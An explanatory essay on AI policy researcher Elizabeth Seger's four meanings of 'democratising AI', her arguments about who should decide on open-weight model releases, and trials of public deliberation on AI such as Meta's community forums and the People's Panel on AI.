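# Elizabeth Seger on public participation and deliberative democracy in AI governance

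## Who Elizabeth Seger is and what she means by democratising AI

Elizabeth Seger, an AI policy researcher trained as a philosopher of science, works on who should decide how artificial intelligence is developed and released. Technology companies often say they are "democratising AI" when they make a product available to everyone. Seger thinks this is a loose use of a political word. In her view, a decision about AI is democratic when the people it affects have had some influence over it, and a product can reach a billion users who had no say in such decisions. She set out this idea in an eight-page paper in 2023, written with four co-authors while she was at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then in Oxford.

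### From trust in experts to AI policy

Seger took a first degree in human biology and society at UCLA, then a master's and a doctorate at Cambridge. According to *Elizabeth Seger*, her profile page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, her doctorate used cases from health care to investigate what could justify a user's trust in an AI system, by analogy with lay people's trust in human experts. Trust is also a theme in her policy work. In a March 2024 podcast, she told the ethicist Wendell Wallach that trust in a product very often depends on trust in institutions and on the assumption that somebody will be liable if things go wrong.

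In 2020, while still a doctoral student, she led a project on epistemic security, which means a society's ability to produce, share and rely on trustworthy information. She finished her doctorate in 2022. At GovAI she led projects on democratisation and on model release, the choice of who gets access to an AI model and how much. She then moved to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, to run its digital policy work.

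Elizabeth Seger is now a Senior Policy Advisor at the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, according to her Tony Blair Institute and OECD pages. Two other pages about her are out of date. Her GovAI affiliate page still lists her as Director of Digital Policy at Demos, and her Tech Policy Press page gives a later Demos title, Associate Director (Digital Policy and AI), which she held in February 2026.

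### Why she wrote the 2023 paper

The paper grew out of a frustration that Seger described to Wallach. Some eighteen months before their conversation, so around the autumn of 2022, she had become "incredibly frustrated" that everyone was using the term "democratising AI" and nobody could explain it. People would tell her that a company had open-sourced its model and had therefore democratised it, and she could not see what the second claim added to the first. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, she called the paper a pushback against AI labs that said "democratise" when they meant "use our product". She described such products as "democracy-washed", meaning that they look good by association with democracy, almost regardless of what the company has done.

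She also told Wallach that companies were using the term as "a stand-in for all things good". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) had already warned against using "democratisation" in that way.

According to a note in the paper, Seger conceived most of the ideas and drafted most of the text. Divya Siddarth, who co-runs the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI decisions, conceived the section on profits. Aviv Ovadya, who helps AI labs set up democratic processes, drafted most of the passage on methods for involving the public. The other two authors, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, gave feedback and support. So the fourfold scheme is largely Seger's, but the practical account of deliberation is largely Ovadya's. When Filan asked Seger which interventions she favoured, she said this was "where my expertise drops off" and referred listeners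 to Ovadya and the Collective Intelligence Project.

The paper's evidence about how people use the word consists of statements by companies and their executives, which can show that a meaning exists but not how common it is. A later study of academic writing, *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), partly fills this gap. It examined papers on machine learning and language technology that had democratisation as an explicit theme, and found that 59% did not explain how the democratising would come about and 75% did not give its purpose. Papers that did name a purpose mainly named wider access and use. A single author did the labelling, so the exact percentages may be imprecise, but the findings independently support Seger's complaint in a body of writing she had not focused on.

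### Four meanings of one word

Democratising the *use* of AI means making it easier for many people to use, much as people spoke of democratising 3D printers once amateurs could buy and run them. The goal is to spread the benefits, from entertainment to advice for people who cannot easily get to a doctor. The obvious way is to cut costs and simplify the interface. The paper's example is Microsoft, which promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all" and to build it into every application.

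Seger and colleagues doubt that wider use of AI is always better, and give AI for drug discovery as an example. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having such a tool, while someone malicious could use it to find new toxins. Its benefits could still be widespread if a designated group of researchers used it under controls and the resulting medicines were available to everyone who needed them.

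Much of the excitement in the AI community is about *development*, which means helping more people design and build AI systems. Supporters hope this will speed up innovation, bring in outsiders who can spot flaws, and produce systems that suit people unlike the engineers at a handful of labs. One method is to share the model. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, let anyone who accepted its terms of use download the model. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive at the time, argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam.

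Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a written description, into an output, such as a picture. Seger gave Wallach an analogy she had heard, in which the weights are like an MP3 file. On its own, the file is a meaningless string of numbers, and it takes a player, here the rest of the software, to turn it into music. People who talk of "open-source AI" very often mean only that the weights are public. Programmers use the term more strictly for ordinary software, where it carries specific conditions about licensing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), a paper from Seger's current employer, uses "open-source AI" in the looser sense, to mean open-weight models.

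Sharing a model is one of several ways to democratise AI development. Companies can also offer computing power, training courses, or tools that let people build models without writing code. Coordinating developers helps too, and the paper's example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteer developers around the world built it over a year, with the AI company Hugging Face organising the effort and the French government paying for it. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (Seger, 2024) describes open-sourcing as one form of model sharing, model sharing as one way to democratise development, and development as one aspect of democratising AI. Publishing a model's weights is therefore a fairly specific step, even if a company calls it "democratising AI".

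Democratising *profits* aims to distribute the wealth that AI brings to the firms that control it, to soften job losses and keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening. Taxation is one way to do this, but the paper's more distinctive example is the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment that AI firms would make voluntarily and then be bound by. A firm that signed would owe a meaningful share of its profits once they passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's total economic output. The money would go to a "Distributor", a body responsible for finding the projects that do the most for human welfare.

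Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called this democratisation when he said that "real democratisation" would have failed if most of the value went to a few companies on the American West Coast. The paper also cites Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who wanted the benefits spread to all of humanity but did not use the word. Filan pressed Seger on a related weakness. Both men were talking about value or benefits, which can spread even if profits don't. If everyone in the world paid GitHub $100 a year for its coding assistant and did useful things with it, people everywhere would benefit but GitHub would keep all the profits.

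Seger conceded much of this. She called profits "an odd category" and agreed that it was far from the most common meaning. The category was originally wider. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, a post she and her colleagues wrote for GovAI's website before the paper, called it the democratisation of *benefits* and credited Siddarth with suggesting it. But benefits overlapped with the other categories, since people also want wider use and development for the sake of the benefits. The paper therefore narrowed the label to profits, which overlaps less but fits the quotations less well.

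The remaining meaning is *governance*, which Seger cares about most. Democratising AI governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI to the people and groups those decisions affect. These decisions include whether to build a system at all, who may use it, and how much risk is acceptable. The paper gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that he wanted both access to artificial general intelligence and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". The goal is for decisions to reflect what the affected people want. Since people want different things, Seger and her colleagues do not expect everyone to like the outcome. They aim for legitimacy, meaning that even people who would have decided otherwise accept the decision as fairly reached and well thought through.

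The methods differ mainly in how people come to take part. A participatory process gathers input from the public, usually from people who have chosen to take part. These volunteers may be quite unlike everybody else, so the results have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, according to the paper. In representative deliberation, a group that mirrors a population holds an informed discussion and makes recommendations. Organisers select the group by sortition, a lottery that usually balances traits such as age, sex and region. In a citizens' assembly, one form of representative deliberation, members hear evidence and question experts, often over several days, before making recommendations.

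### When the meanings pull apart

Seger accepts that the four categories can overlap. For instance, more developers can mean more firms sharing in the profits. But she and her colleagues insist that the categories can also conflict. In their main example, the public wants access to some kind of AI system restricted. Democratic governance then requires a restriction, but this sets back democratic development, which requires access to models. Whoever restricted access could truthfully say that they had democratised AI, and so could a company that ignored the restriction and released the model anyway.

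In the GovAI post, Seger pointed out that democracies often restrict individual choice outside AI too, with speed limits, limits on owning firearms and controls on medicines. Sharing profits widely can conflict with democratic governance in the same way. She gave Filan the hypothetical example of a democratic process that decides against taxing large companies to redistribute their gains.

In the same interview, Seger allowed that a restriction directly conflicts with democratic development only if "democratising development" always means spreading the technology further. Someone who took it to mean giving people a fair chance to shape the systems they live with could accept some restrictions without contradiction. However, the first reading is close to the way companies talk, which is the paper's subject. It also shows how governance differs from the other three meanings. Use, development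 and profits are all things people can have more or less access to, whereas governance is a way of making decisions, including decisions about access. This is why Seger claims that governance takes precedence when the meanings conflict.

Filan raised a point in favour of wide use that the paper had left largely undeveloped. ChatGPT let millions of people try a language model, and people who have tried a technology are better placed to say what rules they want for it. Seger agreed. She said that an informed public is a pillar of democracy, and that her own parents had started texting her questions about AI. Wider use can therefore help democratic governance, but she thinks problems tend to arise when a democratic decision goes against wider access.

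The paper concludes that "AI democratisation" is a mostly unfortunate term. People who only mean that everyone should have access to a system would do better to say "broad accessibility", which doesn't imply anything about what a democratic process would have chosen. This seems right, and companies that made the change would lose only the favourable associations of the word "democratisation".

### The evidence for the wider case

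Readers can test a conceptual argument about the meanings of a word against the way people speak, but only actual attempts at public involvement can show whether it leads to better or more widely accepted decisions about AI. Meta and Anthropic have both experimented with public deliberation on AI, and Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, treat these experiments as promising first steps. Ovadya has worked with labs on such processes, so he has useful experience but is hardly a neutral judge of them.

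Demos has produced two further kinds of evidence. The first comes from expert workshops on imagined crises, which Seger (2026) described in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*. Because the participants were specialists, the workshops bear on the health of public information and only indirectly on public participation. The second comes from Waves, a field trial in English local government. Demos and its partners are testing whether AI tools can make it cheaper and quicker for residents to discuss local decisions, according to New Local's *Making Waves*. Waves tests the ideas Seger supports more directly than the workshops do, but it is not her project. Her former colleague Hannah Perry led its launch, according to Tech Policy Press' *Hannah Perry*.

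## The argument that companies alone should not decide on AI release

Seger ranks democratic governance above the other three meanings of "democratising AI" because of what she thinks makes wider access to a technology valuable. Seger (2023) and her four co-authors gave the argument in their paper on democratisation. It has four steps:

1. Giving more people access to an AI system, or to the profits from it, can help or harm.
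2. Whether it helps depends on the interests and values of the people it affects.
3. Ideally, a democratic process determines what those interests and values call for.
4. So when a democratic decision conflicts with wider access, the democratic decision takes precedence.

A company that publishes a model's weights widens access to it, but hasn't shown that the people affected want this. In her 2024 article, Seger wrote that an open release works against democratic governance if it does not respond to those people's interests and values. Her best example is Stability AI's open release of Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque defended it by saying that he did not want a "centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger pointed out that a single tech company had itself decided to release the model, which can make beautiful pictures but also damaging fake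 images of real people.

If only a designated group could use the drug-discovery tool that can also find toxins, most people would lose little, since they want the medicines and have no use for the software. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the group and how much medical progress to give up for a lower risk of poisoning. Patients with a rare disease that no drug company is studying might want a large group, while healthy people might prefer a small one. A toxicologist can estimate how easily the tool would find a new poison, but expertise in toxicology doesn't determine how to weigh these interests. A company that owned the tool would also have a commercial reason to keep rivals out, whatever the risk.

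### What the public could decide

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2023 against "democratising AI", partly because democracy takes a lot of resources and participants need to know a great deal. When Filan put these objections to Seger, she agreed with much of Himmelreich's argument. Experts already struggle to decide what counts as a high-risk system, she said, so it makes little sense to ask the general public to design the tests. She would ask the public how much risk is acceptable and which values AI should follow, and only when enough is at stake to justify the resources. Experts would brief the participants.

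This division of labour is sensible, but the roles overlap. Suppose a panel decides that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a mass poisoning is tolerable and that one in a thousand is not. If expert estimates for the drug tool cover that whole range, the panel's answer doesn't settle whether to release it. Somebody still has to decide how cautious to be when the experts disagree, and because that is also partly a question of values, an informed panel could reasonably help.

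Himmelreich also argued that democratic control should apply to the institutions that use AI, and that the relevant ones are already subject to it. If the police misuse facial recognition, for instance, citizens should hold the police to account. Seger accepted the point and replied that deciding how the police may use AI is already a form of AI governance. On model release, Himmelreich's argument may support her case, because the institution making the decision is a company that no citizen voted for. Himmelreich could answer that citizens vote for legislatures, which can regulate companies.

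Filan had a more basic doubt about the third step. He suggested that "democratisation" may owe its appeal to equality, and that a majority can vote away a minority's rights. Seger partly conceded the point, saying she was not sure the paper meant to claim that the other kinds of democratisation get their value from democratic process. In her view, a decision is good to the extent that it serves the people it affects, and there are many ways to find out what would serve them. Deciding how to sell water bottles, for example, doesn't require a global panel. She also said that democratic governance of AI isn't inherently good, since the burden of a full process can outweigh its benefits.

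These concessions make Seger's position easier to believe, but they also weaken the claim of precedence. If a democratic process is mainly a way of finding out what serves people, a competent regulator or a conscientious company might sometimes do just as well. Seger therefore needs a further reason not to leave the decision to companies, and hers is power concentration, in which a few actors control a powerful technology and the wealth and influence it brings.

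### Company control and the Deepwater Horizon comparison

Seger worries that companies have unchecked control over a technology that could change everybody's lives, and are too free to decide for themselves what counts as safe. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a faster rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Seger and her co-authors compare the situation to Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in April 2010 while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the Gulf for almost three months. Fishing communities along the coast suffered from decisions they had no part in.

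The comparison is a good argument for outside control of companies, but it supports stronger regulation more directly than it supports public deliberation. The cement meant to seal the well had failed, and a citizens' assembly would not have helped spot that. The well needed competent inspectors who did not depend on the oil industry. After the disaster, the US government broke up the agency that had both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety.

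Public deliberation would have been more useful earlier, in deciding whether to drill in such deep water and how much risk coastal communities should bear for the oil. The equivalent question for AI is whether anyone should publish models with a given dangerous ability. The public may also help watch the regulator, since an agency that works closely with an industry can come to share its outlook. On this comparison, the public can deliberate about how much risk to accept, but specialists should do the daily work of checking that companies stay within that limit.

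### Danger on both sides of the open-weight debate

Open-weight models weaken companies' control, since nobody needs the developer's permission to run them, but Seger sees danger in them too. She told Wallach that there is a "massive control problem on both sides". Keeping models closed may concentrate wealth and influence in a few firms and countries, while publishing everything may let powerful models reach people who want to make weapons or flood the internet with false information. The most convincing case she had heard for corporate control was that three or four owners of an extremely dangerous model are easier to identify and regulate, though she wasn't sure she believed it.

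She blames the polarised debate on three false dichotomies:

- **Fully open or fully closed.** A company can let outsiders use a model through an interface while it keeps the weights. It can also let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, or release it in stages.
- **All models or none.** Most of the safety concerns are about frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Smaller models can be open even if some frontier models are not.
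- **Always open or always closed.** A company can begin with a closed model, study how people use it, and publish the weights later.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) reach a similar view in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, calling openness a tool that is neither all-or-nothing nor inherently good or evil. They thank Seger for comments on the article, so their support is not wholly independent.

Seger also argued that a company that publishes only a model's weights may pass on most of the risk of openness but only some of the benefit. A malicious user can do a great deal with the weights alone, because fine-tuning a finished model is far cheaper than training a new one. Many of the benefits require more than the weights, such as the training code and records of how the developers built the model.

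Openly releasing a model is also much harder to reverse than holding it back. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warned that an open release has no "undo" function. Seger softened this in a summer 2024 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, saying that people often overstate the point. If GitHub and Hugging Face, two of the main sites that host models, took one down, most people would struggle to find a copy. That would limit casual misuse, such as making nude images of somebody, but it would do little against biological weapons, where the danger comes from a few determined people who would keep looking.

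In the same interview, she said that open release is a net benefit in the vast majority of cases. She asked only that people accept a model may one day be too dangerous to publish. She said most people she met at workshops agreed with this but disagreed about when that day would come and which abilities would make a model too dangerous.

### Whether openness disperses power by itself

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, has published an essay that challenges Seger's approach. It treats power concentration as a fundamental risk of AI, as she does, but proposes open models as a remedy. Anyone can adapt an open model for much less than it costs to build one, so small companies and public bodies don't have to depend on a few suppliers. On this view, decentralising AI is a policy goal comparable to breaking up monopolies, and companies that call for restrictions on safety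 grounds may be protecting their market position.

Seger partly agrees. She told Hear This Idea that open models give people real independence, especially governments that would exhaust their budgets if they bought AI services from American firms. But she doubted that open models do much to reduce power concentration, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced ones. Some of the original developer's values would also remain in a model that another country adapted for its public services.

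Seger and colleagues had already suggested that openness can strengthen a company. Outside developers improve its model for free, the company builds their improvements into its own products, and it can then hire people who already know its tools. Widder, Whittaker and West, in *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, likewise found that claims about "open" AI often overlook how concentrated the industry is.

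The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Chatham House essay concedes that creating new models is "prohibitively expensive" and bases its case on the much lower cost of adapting them. Openness can therefore spread power over how people *use* AI while a few firms still decide what the next frontier model will be. Almost nobody will ever adapt a model, and openness does little for those who won't. For Seger this is the main reason to open up decision-making as well. Demos, where she then worked, nonetheless urged Britain to embrace openness in a July 2025 report, according to Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025).

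The essay also objects that licensing AI developers could concentrate the industry further, since large companies can best afford the paperwork. Seger's answer, in her conversation with Wallach, was to impose strict safety duties only above a threshold. The EU, for example, places extra requirements on models trained with over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Firms such as Meta and OpenAI can pay for the required evaluations, and smaller developers below the threshold don't have to. In her view, such rules would slightly limit the power of the largest companies and give others a chance to catch up.

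This is a fair reply to a proposal to license everyone, but it depends on where the line is. Seger called computing power a "terrible proxy" for what a model can do, and defended it only because it gives a clean cutoff. A fixed line will also catch smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. It can also miss small but dangerous models, and Seger acknowledged in the later interview that people could use much smaller models for biological harm.

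### Who should decide on release

Thresholds determine which models a company must test, but not what happens if the tests go badly. Seger told Wallach in March 2024 that neither the EU's rules nor the American ones specified this. A developer that found something alarming could still decide for itself whether to release the model. Seger understood why legislators had stopped there, because nobody yet knew which findings should rule out a release.

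Seger led the group of 22 authors who wrote the 2023 paper on open release, though not all of them endorsed every claim in it. They expected that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, but did not say this of any existing model. They treated the decision to publish as one that people outside the company should influence. They found that, of the four kinds of democratisation, open release does least for governance, because it gives influence to developers and very little to the wider public.

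Seger and colleagues recommend that developers assess the risks before a release, with help from outside testers. The testers need to be able to fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same to bring out dangerous abilities. Governments should enforce these duties when the stakes are high, because a company might otherwise skip the tests or choose friendly assessors. Seger and colleagues also consider making developers liable for harm, but courts can act only after the harm has happened, and only regulation can force a company to comply before it publishes a model.

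The public can take part through deliberation on difficult questions and through changes to the companies themselves. One proposal is a "golden share", a single share that can outvote all the others. A trust would hold it, and the trust's committee could be a sample of the public chosen by lottery. In a milder version, citizens chosen by lottery would pick the members of an oversight board from a list of nominees. These schemes would give the public real power, whereas a company that only consults the public can choose the question and ignore the answer. But a company's owners have little reason to adopt such schemes voluntarily.

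That makes regulation the strongest part of the proposal. Seger and her co-authors want deliberation to shape the rules, partly to stop the AI industry from capturing the regulator. However, the participants they list are developers, open-source communities, academics and civil society, mostly organised groups with positions to defend. For that purpose, there is a good case for also including people chosen by lottery, who have no such positions.

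### Decisions that cross borders

If everyone affected by an AI model should have some influence over it, the relevant public may be the whole world. Seger and her co-authors recognise that national democratic processes stop at national borders, and they discuss deliberation by a sample of the world's population. This is possible in principle, but in a body of 100 people drawn in proportion to population, Britain would have about one seat, and British voters might not accept the body's decision as their own. There is also no global government to carry out its recommendations, so its influence would depend on the states negotiating a treaty or on a company that had promised to listen.

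In February 2026, Seger sat on a panel at University College London that discussed who should set the rules for developing and deploying AI (UCL Political Science, *Democracy In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In two well-known cases, from 2019 and 2025, companies decided on release themselves.

In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. The Chatham House essay recounts OpenAI's argument that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive language on a large scale. OpenAI released the model in stages and, according to Seger and colleagues, gave research institutions access to study its biases and ways of detecting its output. This was cautious, but OpenAI judged the risk itself, and different managers could have published everything at once.

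DeepSeek, a Chinese company, instead published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, though R1 rivalled leading American systems. In a harder case, a developer might remove material about cyberattacks from the training data and find that its model does worse on a hacking test but still passes most of it. Seger would put questions about acceptable risk to the public, such as whether that model is safe enough for anyone to download.

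It is much less clear which public DeepSeek should have asked, or who could have made it comply. A British citizens' assembly might have recommended against the release, and Parliament might have agreed, but a British law would not have stopped a company in China from publishing the weights. Britain could have pressed hosting sites to remove them. According to Seger, that would keep a model from most casual users, but not from someone determined to find a copy.

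## Ways of involving the public and what happened when they were tried on AI

The 2023 paper on democratisation describes four ways people outside AI companies could influence decisions such as a model's release. Aviv Ovadya drafted most of that part of the paper.

### Four routes

The most familiar way to involve the public is through existing democratic institutions. Elected legislators pass laws, and regulators and standards bodies work out the details. Seger and colleagues mention a proposal for an AI agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. Only this route produces legally binding rules for companies. However, the institutions' authority ends at national borders, and Seger and colleagues admit that they can get bogged down in political disputes.

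Multistakeholder bodies can work across borders more easily because their members are organisations with an interest in AI. The Partnership on AI brings together universities, civil society groups, companies and the media, and has produced non-binding agreements on generative AI. Smaller bodies could review risky releases. The paper does not explain how to choose the members, and it concedes that these bodies have a weaker claim to democratic legitimacy than a representative group.

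A participatory process often runs through a website where volunteers submit opinions and vote on other people's. It gives decision-makers a large collection of views. Big exercises are cumbersome and costly, although better software may help. The more serious problem is that people with a stake in the subject are more likely to volunteer. A consultation on AI-generated images, for example, would probably attract many illustrators who fear for their income but few people who had never thought about the subject.

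Representative deliberation addresses this by using sortition to choose the people who make the recommendations. The paper names no weakness of this method, but it suggests lighter versions for simpler questions, which implies that the full version is demanding.

### How representative deliberation works

Suppose a government wants advice on whether companies may publish the weights of models that are good at hacking. A citizens' assembly on this might go as follows:

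1. The government sets the question and says what it will do with the answer.
2. Organisers invite 10,000 people at random, and 500 accept.
3. A second lottery picks 100 of the 500, balanced so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and other traits.
4. The members read a briefing and question experts and interested parties, such as software developers and hospitals that hackers have attacked.
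5. They discuss the question in small groups, with facilitators who stop anyone from dominating.
6. They write recommendations and vote on them, and the government responds in public.

Volunteers and organised groups can still give evidence, but only the members decide what to recommend. Seger and colleagues think this gives the result a stronger claim to legitimacy. A company or a campaign can't win extra seats by mobilising its supporters. Someone who dislikes the outcome can see that people like them had a fair chance of a seat, and that the members heard the arguments before deciding.

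This method only partly avoids the self-selection that comes with using volunteers. In this example, 95% of the people invited did not accept, and those who did may be unusually interested in politics or trusting of government. Balancing the group by age and sex doesn't correct for that.

### Company boards, laws and public spending

Seger supports using these methods in both companies and government. She told Wallach in 2024 that, short of legislation, companies could set up "democratically informed boards" to help guide their decisions. She also pointed to work on using public deliberation to inform new laws and to direct spending on AI safety research and infrastructure. She thought many of these ideas were new and starting to get a foothold.

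A board inside a company could consider a release before it happened, which a legislature rarely can. But the company can usually ignore or abolish a board it created, unless the board has legal powers such as those of a golden share. Public spending seems an easier place to start, because the government already controls the money, and how much to spend on safety research and how much on computing is largely a question of priorities.

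Deliberation on AI legislation has had at least one serious trial. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions. The organisers compared the results with control groups. Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Colorado had repealed and replaced the law by June 2026. A careful deliberation can therefore be out of date within months if no legislature is waiting for its results.

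### Meta's community forums

The 2023 paper cites Meta as a company that had piloted representative deliberation and then scaled it up. Neither the pilots nor the larger exercise was about AI. The pilots were three online assemblies on misleading climate content, which Meta ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. The larger one concerned bullying in virtual reality, and Meta gives its sample as 6,488 people. AI became a subject in 2023, as Meta's overview of its forums shows:

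| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading climate content | 5 | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should deal with users | 5 | 887 |
| November 2025 | Uses of AI agents | 2 | 503 |
| November 2025 | Privacy and rules for wearable devices | 2 | 550 |

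In deliberative polling, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country, and participants get help with internet access and childcare if they need it. They read background material, talk online in groups of eight to ten with an AI system moderating, and question experts. They fill in the same kind of survey before and after, so the organisers can see how opinions changed. This method can include far more people than a citizens' assembly, but its main product is a set of survey answers, and participants have less freedom to write their own proposals.

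The November 2025 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, also involved Microsoft, PayPal and other companies. Participants from India and the United States were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk work but wary of using them for complex medical or financial tasks, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. They were more willing to let agents act if the user had to give final approval, and they wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI. These preferences are sensible and specific enough for a product team to use.

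When Meta announced the forums, Harris (2022) described their recommendations as non-binding in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, but promised that Meta would publish the results and explain any action it took. Meta has since said that the virtual reality forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build virtual worlds on its platform. Meta also reports, in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, that the 2023 forum helped persuade a design team to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default.

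The only evidence of these effects comes from Meta, which might have made the same choices anyway. The choices were also about features, while none of the guiding questions Meta lists for its forums is about whether it should publish the weights of powerful models, as it has done.

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, mainly for governments, companies and experts. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, arranged for members of the public to follow the summit and give a verdict. It planned for 12 people, according to its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023), and 11 took part. The Sortition Foundation chose them at random from across England, balancing the group for age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI and the kind of place they lived in. A panel of 11 could only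 be a rough cross-section of the public.

The panel met for four days. Its members questioned experts, tried AI tools, watched the summit by livestream and attended the AI Fringe, a programme of events held alongside it. According to Tennison and Davies in *Let's give people power over AI*, they arrived mostly afraid of AI and grew more hopeful as they learned the limits of the tools, such as ChatGPT's inability to give them that day's weather.

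Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists the panel's seven recommendations:

- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south
- a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
- efforts to raise awareness of AI across society
- training for people whose work changes, perhaps with money from employers
- a continuing national conversation, in which the panel itself would carry on
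- inclusive collaboration on a vision of how AI should serve human needs
- transparency, for instance through a "flight recorder" for AI models that outsiders could examine when something went wrong

Three of the seven ask for more public involvement, partly because the organisers had asked the panel to imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI. The flight recorder is a more surprising idea and a good one, since it would protect a company's secrets until there was a reason to look. The panel's members had also wanted to hear more during the week's events about climate change, the power of technologists, and practical ways to stop people from using AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

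The members presented their recommendations to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla and the trade association techUK. Four months later, Connected by Data (2024) wrote that the panel was having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. It also wrote that getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously remained a challenge, and it did not identify any decision that the panel had changed. The more solid achievement was speed, which matters because the industry releases new models every few months. The organisers designed and ran the process in six weeks. The lead facilitator had worried that the rush would spoil the deliberation, but concluded that it hadn't.

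### The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange

The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, held on 26 March 2026, was a one-day stakeholder assembly, not a citizens' assembly chosen by lot. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The results can show what a range of informed and interested people thought, but they aren't representative of Scotland's population.

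The three sessions covered infrastructure, AI adoption, and ethics and governance. Experts opened each one, and participants then talked at 13 tables, first in pairs and then as a whole table. Each table wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked the duplicates to see where people agreed. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) says the most significant finding of the day was that several tables independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. Other recommendations include a public register of the algorithms that government uses and a long-term plan for AI infrastructure.

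The University of Edinburgh wrote the 16 recommendations itself, drawing on the discussions, and states that they are not a verbatim record. Its own interests could therefore have influenced them. It recommends that it be the new citizens' assembly's institutional partner, and that the government commit long-term funding to the national supercomputer, which the University hosts. On health data, some participants doubted whether companies should have any access, and the session reached no firm conclusion. In the published version, the University recommends better mechanisms for commercial access, provided that society and science benefit too.

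The report is a set of requests to the British and Scottish governments, so the event's influence depends on how they respond. A standing assembly would be a much bigger step than the Exchange, because it could return to a subject as the technology changed and ask what had happened to its earlier advice.

### Whether deliberation improves decisions

Meta's forums and the People's Panel are good evidence that people without technical training can discuss AI usefully after a few hours or days of preparation, which answers a common objection to involving the public. They provide almost no evidence that public deliberation leads to better decisions about releasing models, because nobody asked the participants to make such a decision. Even if a panel did decide on a release, the result would be hard to judge. A dangerous model might cause no harm for years through luck, and nobody would see the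 benefits of a model that the panel had held back.

Legitimacy would be easier to test. Researchers could tell one group that a company had decided to release a model and another that a citizens' assembly had made the decision, then compare how many opponents of the release accepted the decision in each group. Seger wants decisions that people can accept even when they disagree, so such an experiment would be directly relevant to her case.

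The evidence on trust is less direct so far. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, cites a finding by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that new digital tools and changes in how the government communicated raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the start of the Covid pandemic unusually well. Tang was also assessing reforms she had led. Public participation may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

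### Companies that run their own consultations

Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports her criticisms of the exercises that AI companies run. She argues that the companies set the agenda, so important questions are often excluded, and that the results are only advisory. She also says the methods fall short of established standards, for example because everything happens online, the samples are narrow, or the organisers exclude people who know nothing about AI. She asks whether a process can ever provide real oversight of the organisation that commissioned it.

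The first two complaints fit Meta well, since it chooses the topics and said from the start that the recommendations were non-binding. The complaint about methods fits less well. Although Meta's forums take place online, they have large samples and give every participant the same background material.

Rose's article contains the fullest reply. Like Seger, he wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to do the technical work, so public advice can be useful without being binding. He also suggests consultation could lead to stronger institutions, such as a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would move from public input towards public oversight. This is a reasonable defence of consultation as a first step, and Chwalisz calls the companies' experiments important building blocks. But it leaves her point about the agenda unanswered, since the public can hardly set priorities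 if a company has already chosen the question.

The 2023 paper answers more directly that a company can delegate a decision to a representative group. It argues that companies will often have a reason to do so, because they face conflicting demands and may be glad to let somebody else settle them. This seems plausible for an awkward question about political content, but much less so for the release of a model that cost billions of dollars to train, where a legal duty would probably be necessary.

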